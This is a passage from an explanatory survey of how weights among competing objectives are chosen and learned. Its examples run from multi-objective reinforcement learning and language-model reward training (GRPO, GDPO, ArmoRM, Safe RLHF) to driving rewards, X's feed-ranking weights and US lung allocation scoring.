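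They also found that imposing a complete ranking can interfere with learning. Two versions of their algorithm chose which actions to explore by reducing each action's set of score lists to a single number. One used the set's hypervolume, and the other used its count of undominated members. A third version treated all undominated actions equally. In a task with a straight-line front, the first two versions kept favouring some areas late in training and stopped updating the estimates for others. The third updated its estimates more consistently, but its advantage in performance was small.

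The main drawback of Pareto Q-learning is that it needs a lot of memory. It keeps a table with an entry for every action in every state, and Shah and Jeewa could not run it on Four-Room because the table would have been too large. A neural network can replace the table. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé report that a single network recovered all ten points of the original Deep Sea Treasure front, while one of the two methods they compared it with found only the extreme points.

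### Smooth Chebyshev scalarisation on harder problems

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, built a more demanding set of tests, in which an agent running a simulated city allocates resources such as water and labour to competing needs. Like Celik and colleagues, they trained one neural network for all trade-offs by feeding it weights that were drawn at random for each run and stayed fixed until the run ended.

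For their method, they tried several formulas and chose the smooth version of Chebyshev scalarisation, which takes every shortfall into account. They report that it was the most robust on strongly non-convex fronts, but they give no figures for the weighted sum, so the size of the improvement over it is unclear. Kubo and colleagues used the same formula, and their method had the best average hypervolume rank across eight tasks among the recent methods they compared. Their method also used a new training algorithm, so the result may not be due to the formula alone.

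With the smooth formula, the method of Jiang and colleagues achieved essentially 100 per cent of the ideal hypervolume on the baseline problem, which has a smooth convex front. On two of the hardest problems, which have broken, non-convex fronts and sparse rewards, it achieved 28 and 30 per cent. These were the best averages among the four methods tested, though results on the first of the two varied widely between the five training runs. One difficulty is that an objective may stay at zero until the agent has allocated a lot of resources to it, so an agent aiming for a compromise can spend resources on that objective without raising it above zero.

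They also used an "ordering score" to measure whether an objective's result rises as its weight rises. The score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no relationship. On one problem with 100 needs and 100 resources, a simple network scored 0.82. A network designed for graphs had more than four times the hypervolume but an ordering score of only 0.54. The graph network found much better options overall, but a user who raised the weight on an objective could hardly rely on getting more of it.

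### Several rewards for one language model

Developers of language models also train on several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for staying within a length limit. A popular training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same question. It adds up each answer's weighted rewards, subtracts the group's average total, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the totals are spread. The result determines how strongly training makes each answer more or less likely.

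Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about the size of the differences between total rewards. Suppose a group has two answers, and each can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for being short. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, their totals are 0 and 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the standardised scores are −1 and 1. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, the average and the standard deviation are both 1, and the standardised scores are again −1 and 1. Training therefore encourages the second answer as much when it is short but wrong as when it is short and correct.

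When only one reward varies within a group, the same calculation cancels its weight, so even a reward with a small weight has its full effect. Suppose a group has two answers, and the developer weights correctness at 0.9 and length at 0.1. If both answers are wrong and only one is short enough, the totals are 0 and 0.1, which become −1 and 1. If both are short enough and only one is correct, the totals are 0.1 and 1, which also become −1 and 1.

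The weights do matter when answers in a group differ on both rewards. With two answers, they decide whether a long, correct answer scores higher than a short, wrong one. In larger groups, they also affect how far apart the standardised scores are. But if the questions are hard, the model may rarely answer correctly, and then the answers in most groups will differ only in length. Suppose that out of 100 pairs of answers, 80 differ only in length and 20 only in correctness. Length then provides four times as many full-strength signals as correctness, despite having a ninth of the weight. Reducing its weight further would not change the signals from these pairs.

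In January 2026, researchers at NVIDIA proposed GDPO, which standardises each reward separately before combining them. In the first example, an answer that earns one more reward than its rival now scores 1, and an answer that earns two more scores 2. If the developer applies the weights after standardising, a difference in length alone gives scores of −0.1 and 0.1, and a difference in correctness alone gives −0.9 and 0.9. Over the 100 pairs, the total signal strength is 80 × 0.1 = 8 for length and 20 × 0.9 = 18 for correctness.

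The weights still do not set a fixed exchange rate between the rewards. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation makes a reward count for more when few answers in the group earn it, or nearly all do. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, one is correct and four are short enough. The standard deviations are about 0.33 and 0.5, so with equal weights, being correct adds about 3 to an answer's score and being short enough adds 2. If four answers to the next question are correct and four are short enough, each reward adds 2.

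Separate standardisation can reverse the order of two answers. With weights of 0.45 for correctness and 0.55 for length, the plain weighted sum puts a short but wrong answer above a correct but long one. In the group with one correct answer, separate standardisation puts the correct one first, because its weighted lead on correctness is about 1.36 (0.45 × 3.02), while the short answer's weighted lead on length is 1.1 (0.55 × 2). GRPO never reverses the order within a group, because it subtracts the same number from every total and divides by the same positive number. A developer who wants the weights to mean the same thing for every question could standardise each reward with one fixed number throughout training, but would have to choose that number.

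## How weights are learned from data

The researchers in those experiments made up their weights. A designer can instead learn weights from data, most directly from people's choices between options. Other methods adjust the weights during training or let each user set them afterwards, and some of these use no information about anyone's preferences.

### Fitting weights to comparisons

To fit weights to comparisons, a designer shows people pairs of options, records their choices, and searches for the weights that make those choices most probable. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. For options scored on several objectives, it is

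P(A chosen over B) = σ(w·(f(A) − f(B)))

where f(A) is the list of A's scores. The dot means that one multiplies each difference in scores by its weight and adds the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the total into a probability, so that equal options give 50 per cent and a lead of 2.2 gives 90 per cent.

Suppose 70 per cent of people choose A, which scores (10, 0) on safety and progress, over B, which scores (0, 10). Then 10(w1 − w2) ≈ 0.85, so the safety weight w1 exceeds the progress weight w2 by about 0.085. Weights of 0.1 and 0.015 fit this result, and so do weights of 5 and 4.915. The first pair makes safety almost seven times as important as progress, while the second makes them nearly equal.

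A comparison between C, at (4, 4), and a manoeuvre at (3, 3) supplies the missing information, because its outcome depends on w1 + w2. If 60 per cent choose C, the weights are about 0.245 and 0.160, and a unit of safety is worth 1.5 units of progress. If 99 per cent choose C, the weights are about 2.34 and 2.26, and a unit of safety is worth 1.04 units of progress. The ratio changes, even though people's answers about A and B are the same in both cases, because the model assumes that people are equally error-prone on every pair. If they almost always choose C but still split 70 to 30 over A and B, the fitted weights imply that A and B are nearly equal, because the model cannot represent A and B as harder to compare.

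Developers of language models usually replace the weighted sum with a neural network that takes a request and an answer and outputs one number, and they fit it with the same formula. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert points out that this number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, the annotators' culture, the design of the interface and much else. The network still trades these off against each other, but nobody can tell by inspecting it how much of one makes up for a loss in another.

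### Weights that depend on the request

One list of weights may not suit every request. People probably care more about caution in an answer about medicines than in a limerick. A reward model called ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang and colleagues published in 2024, therefore chooses the weights anew for each request. Its score for an answer y to a request x is

R(x, y) = g1(x)·r1(x, y) + ... + g19(x)·r19(x, y)

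where r1 to r19 are predicted ratings on 19 objectives, such as honesty, verbosity and safety. The developers first fit the ratings to data in which people or other models have scored answers on each objective. They then train a small "gating" network, which reads only the request and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. They fit this network to pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula and leave the ratings alone.

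ArmoRM applies the same weights to all answers to the same request, so it still ranks them with an ordinary weighted sum. The relative weights vary between requests, unlike the fixed weights in Harsanyi's theorem. That seems right here, since a unit of caution is worth more in some conversations than in others.

On RewardBench, a test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while a standard Bradley–Terry model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model scored 83.6. The gating network may account for only part of the gain, because ArmoRM also used the ratings and a correction that stops longer answers from scoring well merely for their length. Every pair in RewardBench has a designated winner, so the test cannot measure how a reward model handles answers that people find incomparable. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic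 Alignment*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) also note that the datasets this approach combines do not define their attributes consistently.

### Weights that change during training

Alex Kendall, Yarin Gal and Roberto Cipolla proposed in 2018 that a network trained on several tasks should learn its own weights from how noisy each task is. For two losses, L1 and L2, their method minimises

L1/(2·s1²) + log s1 + L2/(2·s2²) + log s2

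where s1 and s2 are estimates of the noise that training adjusts along with the network. A large s1 reduces the weight on the first loss, and the term log s1 stops training from making s1 infinite.

For a loss L, the best value of s² is L itself, so the weight settles near 1/(2L). A loss of 100 gets a weight of 0.005 and a loss of 0.01 gets a weight of 50, so both contribute 0.5. Substituting the best s back into the formula leaves half the logarithm of each loss plus a constant. The method therefore treats a 1 per cent reduction in one loss as equal to a 1 per cent reduction in any other, and it no longer matters whether a loss is measured in centimetres or metres. But the formula sets this exchange rate regardless of anyone's opinion about the tasks.

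Kendall and colleagues tested the method on small images of street scenes, using one network to label each pixel, separate individual objects and estimate distances. Labelling accuracy, measured by how well predicted and true regions overlap, was 50.1 per cent with equal weights and 63.4 per cent with learned ones. The best fixed weights they found by searching gave 62.8 per cent, which is nearly all of the improvement.

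Another approach sets a limit on one objective and learns the weight that enforces it. To maximise progress subject to a safety score of at least 4, the planner maximises progress + λ·(safety − 4). It raises the multiplier λ while safety is below 4 and lowers it, though never below zero, while safety is above 4. Suppose the available manoeuvres vary continuously, and a manoeuvre with a safety score of s has a progress score of 10 − s²/10. For a given λ, the planner then chooses s = 5λ. If λ starts at 0 and increases by a tenth of the shortfall at each step, it rises to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 and approaches 0.8, where safety is exactly 4. This is equivalent to a fixed safety weight of 0.44 when the two weights sum to 1.

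If A, B and C are the only manoeuvres, the multiplier λ never settles. The planner picks B when λ is below 1 and A when λ is above 1, so it alternates between them and never picks C, the only manoeuvre that satisfies the limit without overshooting it. A learned multiplier is still a weight, so no value of it can make the planner pick an option in a dent.

Safe RLHF, a method that Josef Dai and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a multiplier to train language models. Annotators compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the developers fit a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harmlessness comparisons. Training then maximises helpfulness, and the multiplier on cost rises whenever the average cost exceeds a set limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers to the researchers' test prompts fell from 53 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Instead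 of an exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness, the designer chooses the limit, which may be easier to discuss with a regulator.

The annotators agreed with each other about 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, but only about 62 per cent when they had to give one overall preference. Asking people to combine the objectives seems to add disagreement that is not present in their views on each one.

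### Fixed against adaptive weights

Between about 2018 and 2022, researchers proposed many other methods for balancing tasks during training, most of which recalculate the combination of losses or gradients at every step. Two papers from 2022 found that these methods added little. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Vitaly Kurin and colleagues set every weight to 1 and concentrated on ordinary training settings, such as those that stop a network from memorising its data. This matched or beat the specialised methods on image tasks and simulated robot-arm tasks. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Derrick Xin and colleagues trained networks on translation and image tasks with many different fixed weights and plotted the resulting trade-offs. The specialised methods did not produce better trade-offs than the fixed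 weights.

The choice of weights still matters. Xin and colleagues had to sweep over the weights to trace their curve, and the street-scene experiment shows how badly equal weights can do when the losses differ greatly in size. The two results suggest that earlier comparisons often made new methods look better than they were by testing them against carelessly tuned alternatives.

More recent work on language models is more favourable to adaptive weights. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts the reward weights during training, and reports better trade-offs than fixed weights on mathematical reasoning, in fewer training steps. The GDPO proposal of January 2026 also supports them to some extent, since it starts from the finding that standardising a combined reward can cancel the weights a developer chose. These results are compatible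 with those of 2022. Some rewards are much easier to learn than others, so a weight that suits the start of training may not suit the end. Tuning fixed weights properly also means repeating the training run many times, which is practical for a small image network but not for a large language model. An adaptive method can therefore be worth using even if an exhaustive search over fixed weights would match it.

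### Weights the user sets

Developers can also postpone the choice of weights until somebody uses the system. "Rewarded soups", a method that Alexandre Ramé and colleagues published in 2023, makes one copy of a pre-trained model for each reward and trains each copy on its own reward alone. If θ1 and θ2 are the two lists of network parameters that result, a user who wants a weight of λ on the first reward gets the model with parameters

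λ·θ1 + (1 − λ)·θ2

Eleven trade-offs between two rewards then require two training runs instead of eleven. Averaging the networks' parameters works here because both copies start from the same model and stay close to it; averaging two networks would normally produce nonsense. In the researchers' tests, the averaged models came close to models trained separately for each trade-off. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues think this kind of shortcut may be necessary when there are many objectives, since most existing algorithms are efficient only for two to four.

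The alternative is to train one network that takes the weights as an input, as Celik and colleagues do. In the method of Kubo and colleagues, such a network estimates the future score on each objective separately, then combines the scores into a single direction for improvement. With smooth Chebyshev scalarisation, this direction is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the current shortfalls. Suppose the user weights safety and progress equally, the ideal point is (10, 10), the smoothing parameter is 1, and the policy currently scores 8 on safety and 3 on progress. The weighted shortfalls are 1 and 3.5, so a unit of progress counts about 12 times (e^2.5) as much as a unit of safety in the next update. This ratio falls as progress catches up, even though the user's weights stay fixed.

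Both methods assume that the user can state a list of weights, or at least move a slider until the result looks right. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues describe an agent that needs even less from its user. It learns a set of policies in advance, then watches how the user reacts to each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its estimate of their preferences and switches to another policy.

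### How forced choices build in completeness

When annotators have to pick a winner, those who find two options incomparable may pick at random. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B, and 90 per cent of them prefer A+, a slightly safer version of A, to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two results gives A and B equal rewards and gives A+ a reward 2.2 higher. It then predicts that 90 per cent will choose A+ over B, but if the annotators find A+ and B incomparable too, they will still split evenly.

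Collecting the missing comparison does not solve the problem. With equal numbers of answers for all three pairs, the best fit is:

| Pair | Share who choose the first option | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ and B | 50% | 64% |
| A and B | 50% | 36% |

The model is wrong about every pair, and more answers in the same proportions would not change its predictions. A designer could notice the misfit by comparing the predictions with the data, but not by checking only how often the model picks the majority's choice, because two of the pairs have no majority.

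Such a pattern can arise even if every annotator has complete preferences. Half of them might firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B because their weights differ, in which case a small improvement to A would change few minds. To distinguish this disagreement from indecision, a designer would have to give the same person the same pair several times.

Benavoli and colleagues model a single person who cannot compare the options. She has two utility functions, and whenever she must choose, she draws a weight at random from a distribution around some average t. If the spread of the weights is small, the probability that she chooses x over y is approximately

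Φ( (t·d1 + (1 − t)·d2) / (τ·|d1 − d2|) )

where d1 and d2 are x's leads on the two utilities, τ is the standard deviation of her weight, and Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the number in brackets. The denominator measures how strongly the two utilities disagree, so her choices are least consistent when the objectives conflict.

Suppose the junction scores are her utilities, t is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. She chooses A over B half of the time and A+, at (10.5, 0), over B about 55 per cent of the time, but she almost always chooses A+ over A. To a robot that assumes the same noise for every pair, she would look perfectly reliable in one comparison and close to random in another. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start" because they force such choices.

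That verdict is harsher than their formula justifies. The numerator is an ordinary weighted sum with weight t, so forced choices do contain information about her average weight, and a model that allowed noise to grow with conflict could also estimate the spread. Such a model still could not distinguish between her having no settled weight and her applying a settled weight erratically. Their simulation does not settle the matter either, because the simulated person had a single utility function and therefore complete preferences. In 1,000 runs, a robot learned from 30 of her noisy choices. A robot that kept only a best guess of her utility never deferred to her, while robots that tracked their own uncertainty sometimes did. This supports representing uncertainty, but not specifically incompleteness.

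Wang calls a related difficulty the unreliability problem. If he chooses Lisbon over Barcelona, he may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and deliberated until he preferred it. The recorded choice is the same in each case, so a system trained on it would learn a preference for Lisbon. That would be correct in the first case, wrong in the second, and in the third correct only about the preference he ended up with.

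### Adding a "tie" or "cannot compare" button

The obvious fix is to let annotators decline to pick a winner, and some interfaces already do. Lambert contrasts the five-point scale of the LMArena website, which has a tie in the middle, with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models, which forced annotators to lean one way. In a set of 57,477 comparisons from LMArena, released in 2024 for a prediction contest, 31 per cent were ties. But Lambert adds that almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer, so most of this information is not used to train the reward model.

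Using the ties requires a formula that gives them a probability. Roger Davidson proposed one in 1970. If the first option leads by d, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie are in the ratio

e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : v

where v is larger for people who declare ties more readily. Suppose half of the annotators call A and B a tie and the rest split evenly, so that d is 0 and v is 2. Suppose also that comparisons between A+ and A put A+ ahead by 2. The model then predicts that ties between A+ and B fall to 39 per cent and that 53 per cent choose A+. Annotators who find both pairs incomparable would go on pressing the tie button half of the time. Davidson's formula thus treats a tie as a sign that two options are close in value, and makes the same mistake as the forced choice in a milder form.

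Jinghong Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested Davidson's formula and a similar one in a method that trains language models directly on comparisons. On translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs to the ordinary method made the results worse, but the versions with a tie formula used the same pairs without losing quality. The tied pairs also kept the trained model closer to its starting point. Recording ties therefore has a practical benefit, but the experiments tested answers of similar quality, not answers that people could not compare.

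In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues already gave people a "cannot compare" option when asking them to judge pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a game. People could also prefer one clip or call the two equally good. The researchers counted an "equally good" answer as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that people could not compare. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) describe discarding such answers as a common workaround, but object that it treats a reasonable response to conflicting objectives as a failure of the person answering.

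Wang doubts that annotators could use the button properly. They would have to distinguish incomparability from both indifference and uncertainty, which he thinks requires rigorous conceptual work, and a small panel of trained experts would not represent the public. The objection is strong against a button labelled "incommensurable" but weaker against one labelled "I can't choose", an option that ordinary participants in the laboratory experiments used in a fairly orderly way. The designer can then use the small-improvement test to check for indifference, though not for uncertainty.

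### What four possible answers can identify

Drago and colleagues work out what a system could learn if annotators had all four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they cannot be compared. The person answering has several utility functions. With two of them, let d1 and d2 be the first option's leads. Each answer gets a score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (d1 + d2)/2 |
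| Second is better | −(d1 + d2)/2 |
| Equal | a |
| Cannot compare | g·\|d1 − d2\|/√2 + b |

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The constants a and b set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and g sets how sensitive she is to conflict. With a single utility function and no "cannot compare" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's. Also removing ties gives the Bradley–Terry model.

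The passenger's safety weight ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and the totals at the two ends can serve as her utility functions. A's total is 4 below B's at one end and 4 above it at the other. With g = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0, the model predicts that she answers "cannot compare" 84 per cent of the time. Replacing A with A+ raises this to 85 per cent. When she compares A+ with A, her most likely answer is that A+ is better. The model therefore reproduces the small-improvement pattern, which neither Bradley–Terry nor Davidson's formula can do.

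It also shows that discarding the pairs people could not compare removes the information about conflict between the two utilities. Among the answers in which people chose an option, the first option's share is exactly σ(d1 + d2). A designer who keeps only those answers therefore recovers only the sum of the two utilities, which gives a single complete ranking.

Keeping all four answers reveals more about a person's utilities but does not fully determine them. Drago and colleagues prove that, given sufficiently varied comparisons, their model identifies the sum of the utilities. It identifies the differences between them only up to an unknown scale, because a person with widely differing utilities and a low sensitivity to conflict gives the same answers as one with similar utilities and a high sensitivity. For the passenger, a range of 0.3 to 0.7 with g = 0.25 fits exactly as well as a range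 of 0.4 to 0.6 with g = 0.5, so her answers determine the middle of her range but not its width. The width matters because a manoeuvre at (16, 0) beats B at every weight in the narrower range but is incomparable with B in the wider one.

With three or more utility functions the ambiguity is worse, since infinitely many sets of utilities produce the same answers even if the sensitivity is known. Fitting the model is also harder. A Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum has a convex loss, so a search that keeps going downhill ends at the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that treats "cannot compare" sensibly has a convex loss when there are two or more objectives. They offer a procedure that finds the best fit for two objectives and leave the case of three open.

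Some of these limits may be due to the particular formula. Its "cannot compare" score depends on how far apart d1 and d2 are, even if both are positive and the first option is plainly better. Requiring a clear preference to be more likely than "cannot compare" in such cases would cap g at about 0.71 for two objectives. This would narrow the possible ranges but not single one out. The researchers conjecture that four answers can never identify an arbitrary number of objectives. Safe RLHF avoids part of the problem by asking about each objective separately, which shows which response people find safer and which they find more helpful. The relative weight of safety and helpfulness then has to come from another source.

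## How weights are set in deployed systems

Engineers usually set the weights in deployed systems by adjusting them until the system behaves acceptably, though occasionally a committee sets them. Few of these people claim that the weights reflect a considered view of how much progress a unit of safety is worth, or how many miles of transport a patient's urgency justifies.

### Driving

Engineers tune a planner's weights by running it through test scenarios. Wang notes that much of the engineering literature on trajectory planning is about how sensitive the algorithms are to this tuning, and which general ranges of weights keep a planner reliable in different driving conditions. But weights within such a range can trade safety against progress at very different rates.

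In Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, one planner's default weights have included 10 for progress, 10 for sideways comfort, 5 for closeness to obstacles ahead, 2 for drifting from the centre of the lane and 1 for jerky acceleration. Each term has its own units, and a separate check discards any trajectory predicted to hit something, so the higher weight on comfort doesn't mean that Baidu cares more about comfort than about collisions.

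Researchers who train driving policies by reinforcement learning put similar terms into the reward. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sort these terms into safety, comfort, progress and compliance with traffic rules. They criticise how the published functions aggregate the objectives and ignore the driving context. For example, a fixed weight on progress is the same on an empty motorway as outside a school.

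In *Reward (mis)design for autonomous driving*, Brad Knox and colleagues test reward functions for driving by comparing three trips. The car arrives, crashes on the way, or never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone prefers arriving to staying parked, and staying parked to crashing. The researchers add up the rewards for each trip and check whether the totals have the same order. Some functions score crashing above staying parked because they give so much reward for the distance the car covers before the crash.

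If the order is right, there is some probability p of arriving at which the function is indifferent between driving and staying put:

p × (total for arriving) + (1 − p) × (total for crashing) = total for staying parked

Suppose a function gives 10 for completing a trip of 1 km, −90 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. Driving then scores the same as staying parked when the probability p of completing a trip is 0.9. At that rate the car completes nine trips for every crash, or crashes once every 9.5 km, and any policy that crashes less often scores better than staying parked. To move the threshold to one crash every 100,000 km, the designer would need a crash penalty of about a million. Penalties that large are awkward in training because an untrained policy crashes constantly and would quickly learn not to move.

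For nine published reward functions, Knox and colleagues could calculate how often a policy can crash before the function ranks driving below staying parked. Even the strictest function ranks driving higher for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

These were research projects, mostly in simulators, and surely none of the researchers would put such a policy on a road. The calculation also matters less for a car that has learned never to crash, because it doesn't have to trade a crash against arriving. But it shows that a reward can produce decent driving in training while containing an exchange rate between crashes and arrivals that its designers would immediately reject.

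### Trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) write in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that all the papers in that audit reported designing their rewards by trial and error. They also surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners, 92 per cent of whom said they had designed their most recent reward function this way.

They then watched 30 people do it, nearly all of them students who had studied or used reinforcement learning. Participants had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm and wrote four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

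A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have expressed the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of participants used a more elaborate reward, and 53 per cent submitted one under which the best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and gave them rewards of 1 and −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent can eat ten times before it gets thirsty again. The walk to the food gives 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, the meals give 10 and the thirsty walk back gives −9, which averages about 0.13 per step. Staying at the water gives 0.3 for every step without thirst, so the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat.

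The rewards are a sensible ranking of how good each situation is, but the algorithm adds them up over time. Most participants (83 per cent) judged each situation on its own, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate.

Booth and colleagues also found that people fit rewards to the algorithm they are using. Of the 22 participants they could assess for this, 15 had tried and dropped a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, they ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the trained agent did the task. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had almost no correlation.

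Professional teams have more than an hour, and the study used only one small grid. But the goal was much clearer than any a car designer has to work with. The participants knew exactly which outcomes were better, and over half of them still wrote numbers that implied a different ranking. A published weight is therefore poor evidence of its designer's preferences, even if those preferences are complete.

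### Feed ranking

Social media platforms usually predict how likely a user is to click on, like or share each post, and rank the posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) report in *Choosing the Right Weights* that employees typically choose the weights using A/B tests (which show different versions to different users), surveys and their own judgement. More automated methods exist, but platforms like simple weights because people can understand them and use them to steer the product.

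In 2023, Twitter, now called X, published the weights in its recommendation algorithm. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists those for likes, retweets, replies and profile clicks, and reports that the company had already revised the weights and replaced the original ones in the public code. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the weight for a reply that the tweet's author then engages with, and helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives the approximate weight for reporting a tweet.

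| Predicted action | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2 |
| Click on a profile | 12 | 24 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 150 |
| Report | about −369 | −738 |

If a user is certain to like a post, that adds 0.5 to the post's score. A 0.14 per cent probability that the user will report the post cancels that gain, because a report has a weight of −369 and 0.0014 × 369 is about 0.5.

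*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* concludes from these weights that controversial posts systematically outrank agreeable ones. This doesn't follow from the weights alone, because the formula multiplies them by probabilities. If likes are 27 times as common as replies, the two contribute equally to the average score. According to Twitter's notes on the code, the engineers first chose weights that made each kind of engagement contribute about the same amount on average, and later adjusted them from time to time to improve the platform's metrics.

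The figure of 27 originally reflected mostly how rare replies were, but it still acts as an exchange rate between replies and likes. If one post is a percentage point more likely than another to get a reply, the other has to be 27 percentage points more likely to get a like to match its score. Nobody at Twitter seems to have claimed that a reply is worth 27 likes to the reader.

Publishing the weights also reveals less than it seems to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that Twitter's release left out the trained models that predict engagement and the data behind them. An outsider could see the weight on a reply but not which posts the system expected to get replies.

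PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X published new code in January 2026 and that Elon Musk promised further releases every four weeks. According to the accompanying notes, quoted by helloai, the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". The ranking now uses a neural network derived from the Grok language model, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), which also describes a May 2026 update that lets outsiders run the whole pipeline.

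The network only predicts what users will do, and the last step is still a weighted sum. The January release showed the formula without its weights. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, more recent code includes them, with sixty probabilities and sixty weights, and the weight on a like is still 0.5. The weight on a reply has reportedly dropped to 5, which would make a reply worth 10 likes instead of 27. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* expresses doubt that partial releases bring much clarity, since the role of the Grok model remains uncertain. Such releases do at least let outsiders see when the relative weights change, but they don't explain the changes.

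### Weights as measures of reliability

Milli and colleagues ask how a platform should choose such weights. In their model, one of two items is more valuable to the user, and the platform sees only noisy predictions of the user's behaviour. A behaviour is "value-faithful" to the extent that the user is more likely to do it with the better item. The platform wants to maximise the probability of ranking the better item first, which means making the expected gap between the two scores as large as possible relative to the noise. The best weight on each behaviour is then proportional to

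value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction

Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, while clicks have 0.2 and 0.01. Dividing value-faithfulness by variance gives 10 for likes and 20 for clicks, so clicks should get twice the weight of likes, even though likes are twice as faithful to what the user values.

Content producers can try to manipulate the behaviours, for instance with clickbait headlines. In the model, this doesn't change which weights are best for users, because the two producers put in the same effort and cancel each other out. But the effort leaves the producers worse off, and the weights that are best for them favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate. The platform therefore has to decide how much the producers' interests count, because the formula for users doesn't determine that.

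Milli and colleagues tested their formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. Facebook gave each emoji reaction, including the angry one, five times the weight of a like. The researchers estimated new weights from each month's data and used them to rank the next month's popular links. The new weights favoured the "love" and "wow" reactions. The top links had more value to users, less misinformation and better sources than the top links under Facebook's weights.

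The result for user value follows partly from the researchers' definition of a reaction's value as how strongly it correlates with "love". A fairer comparison is with weights that use the same definition but ignore noise, and their formula also performed better there. The improvements in misinformation and source quality are more impressive, because the researchers did not design the formula to improve either.

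In this model, a weight measures how well a behaviour indicates a single underlying value, rather than the rate at which one value trades against another. The model assumes that one item is better for the user, so it too assumes completeness. If a user finds a long investigative article and a funny video incomparable, there is no true ranking to predict, however accurate the weights are.

### Organ allocation

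Lung allocation in the United States is the clearest case of people deliberately choosing weights to express values. Since March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which writes the national rules, has ranked candidates by a composite score out of 100.

| Goal | What earns the points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Short expected survival without a transplant | 25 |
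| Outcome | Long expected survival after a transplant, up to five years | 25 |
| Patient access | Being under 18 (20 points), having been a living donor (5) | 25 |
| Biological disadvantage | Blood type, immune sensitivity and height (5 each) | 15 |
| Efficiency | Lower travel costs and shorter distance (5 each) | 10 |

Each additional year of expected survival after the transplant adds 5 points for outcome. Having previously donated an organ is therefore worth as much as one more expected year, and being under 18 is worth as much as four. Points for urgency rise more and more steeply as a candidate gets sicker. The score is thus a weighted sum of transformed measurements, and the exchange rate between urgency and outcome depends on how ill the candidate is.

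A committee that included transplant professionals and patients chose the weights. First, members of the public and professionals used the analytic hierarchy process to compare goals two at a time and say how much more important one was than the other. A calculation converted their answers into weights. The committee considered these weights alongside simulations of how different weights would affect deaths, access and travel. It then put its proposal out for public comment before the network's board approved it.

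The weights in the new transplant allocation score come about as close to a considered preference as those in any deployed weighted sum. Participants in the weighting exercise could rate two goals as equally important, but they could not call them incomparable. The previous score gave urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant, which it measured over one year. The new score weights the two equally and measures survival over five years. No medical finding could have shown that either ratio was correct, and calling urgency twice as important as survival doesn't determine how much of one to trade for the other until someone specifies the units.

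The committee also had to adjust the score after it came into use, because candidates with blood type O were getting fewer transplants than intended. In September 2023 the network changed how it awards points for blood type but kept the maximum at five. Weights need to be checked against their effects even when people choose them through public deliberation.

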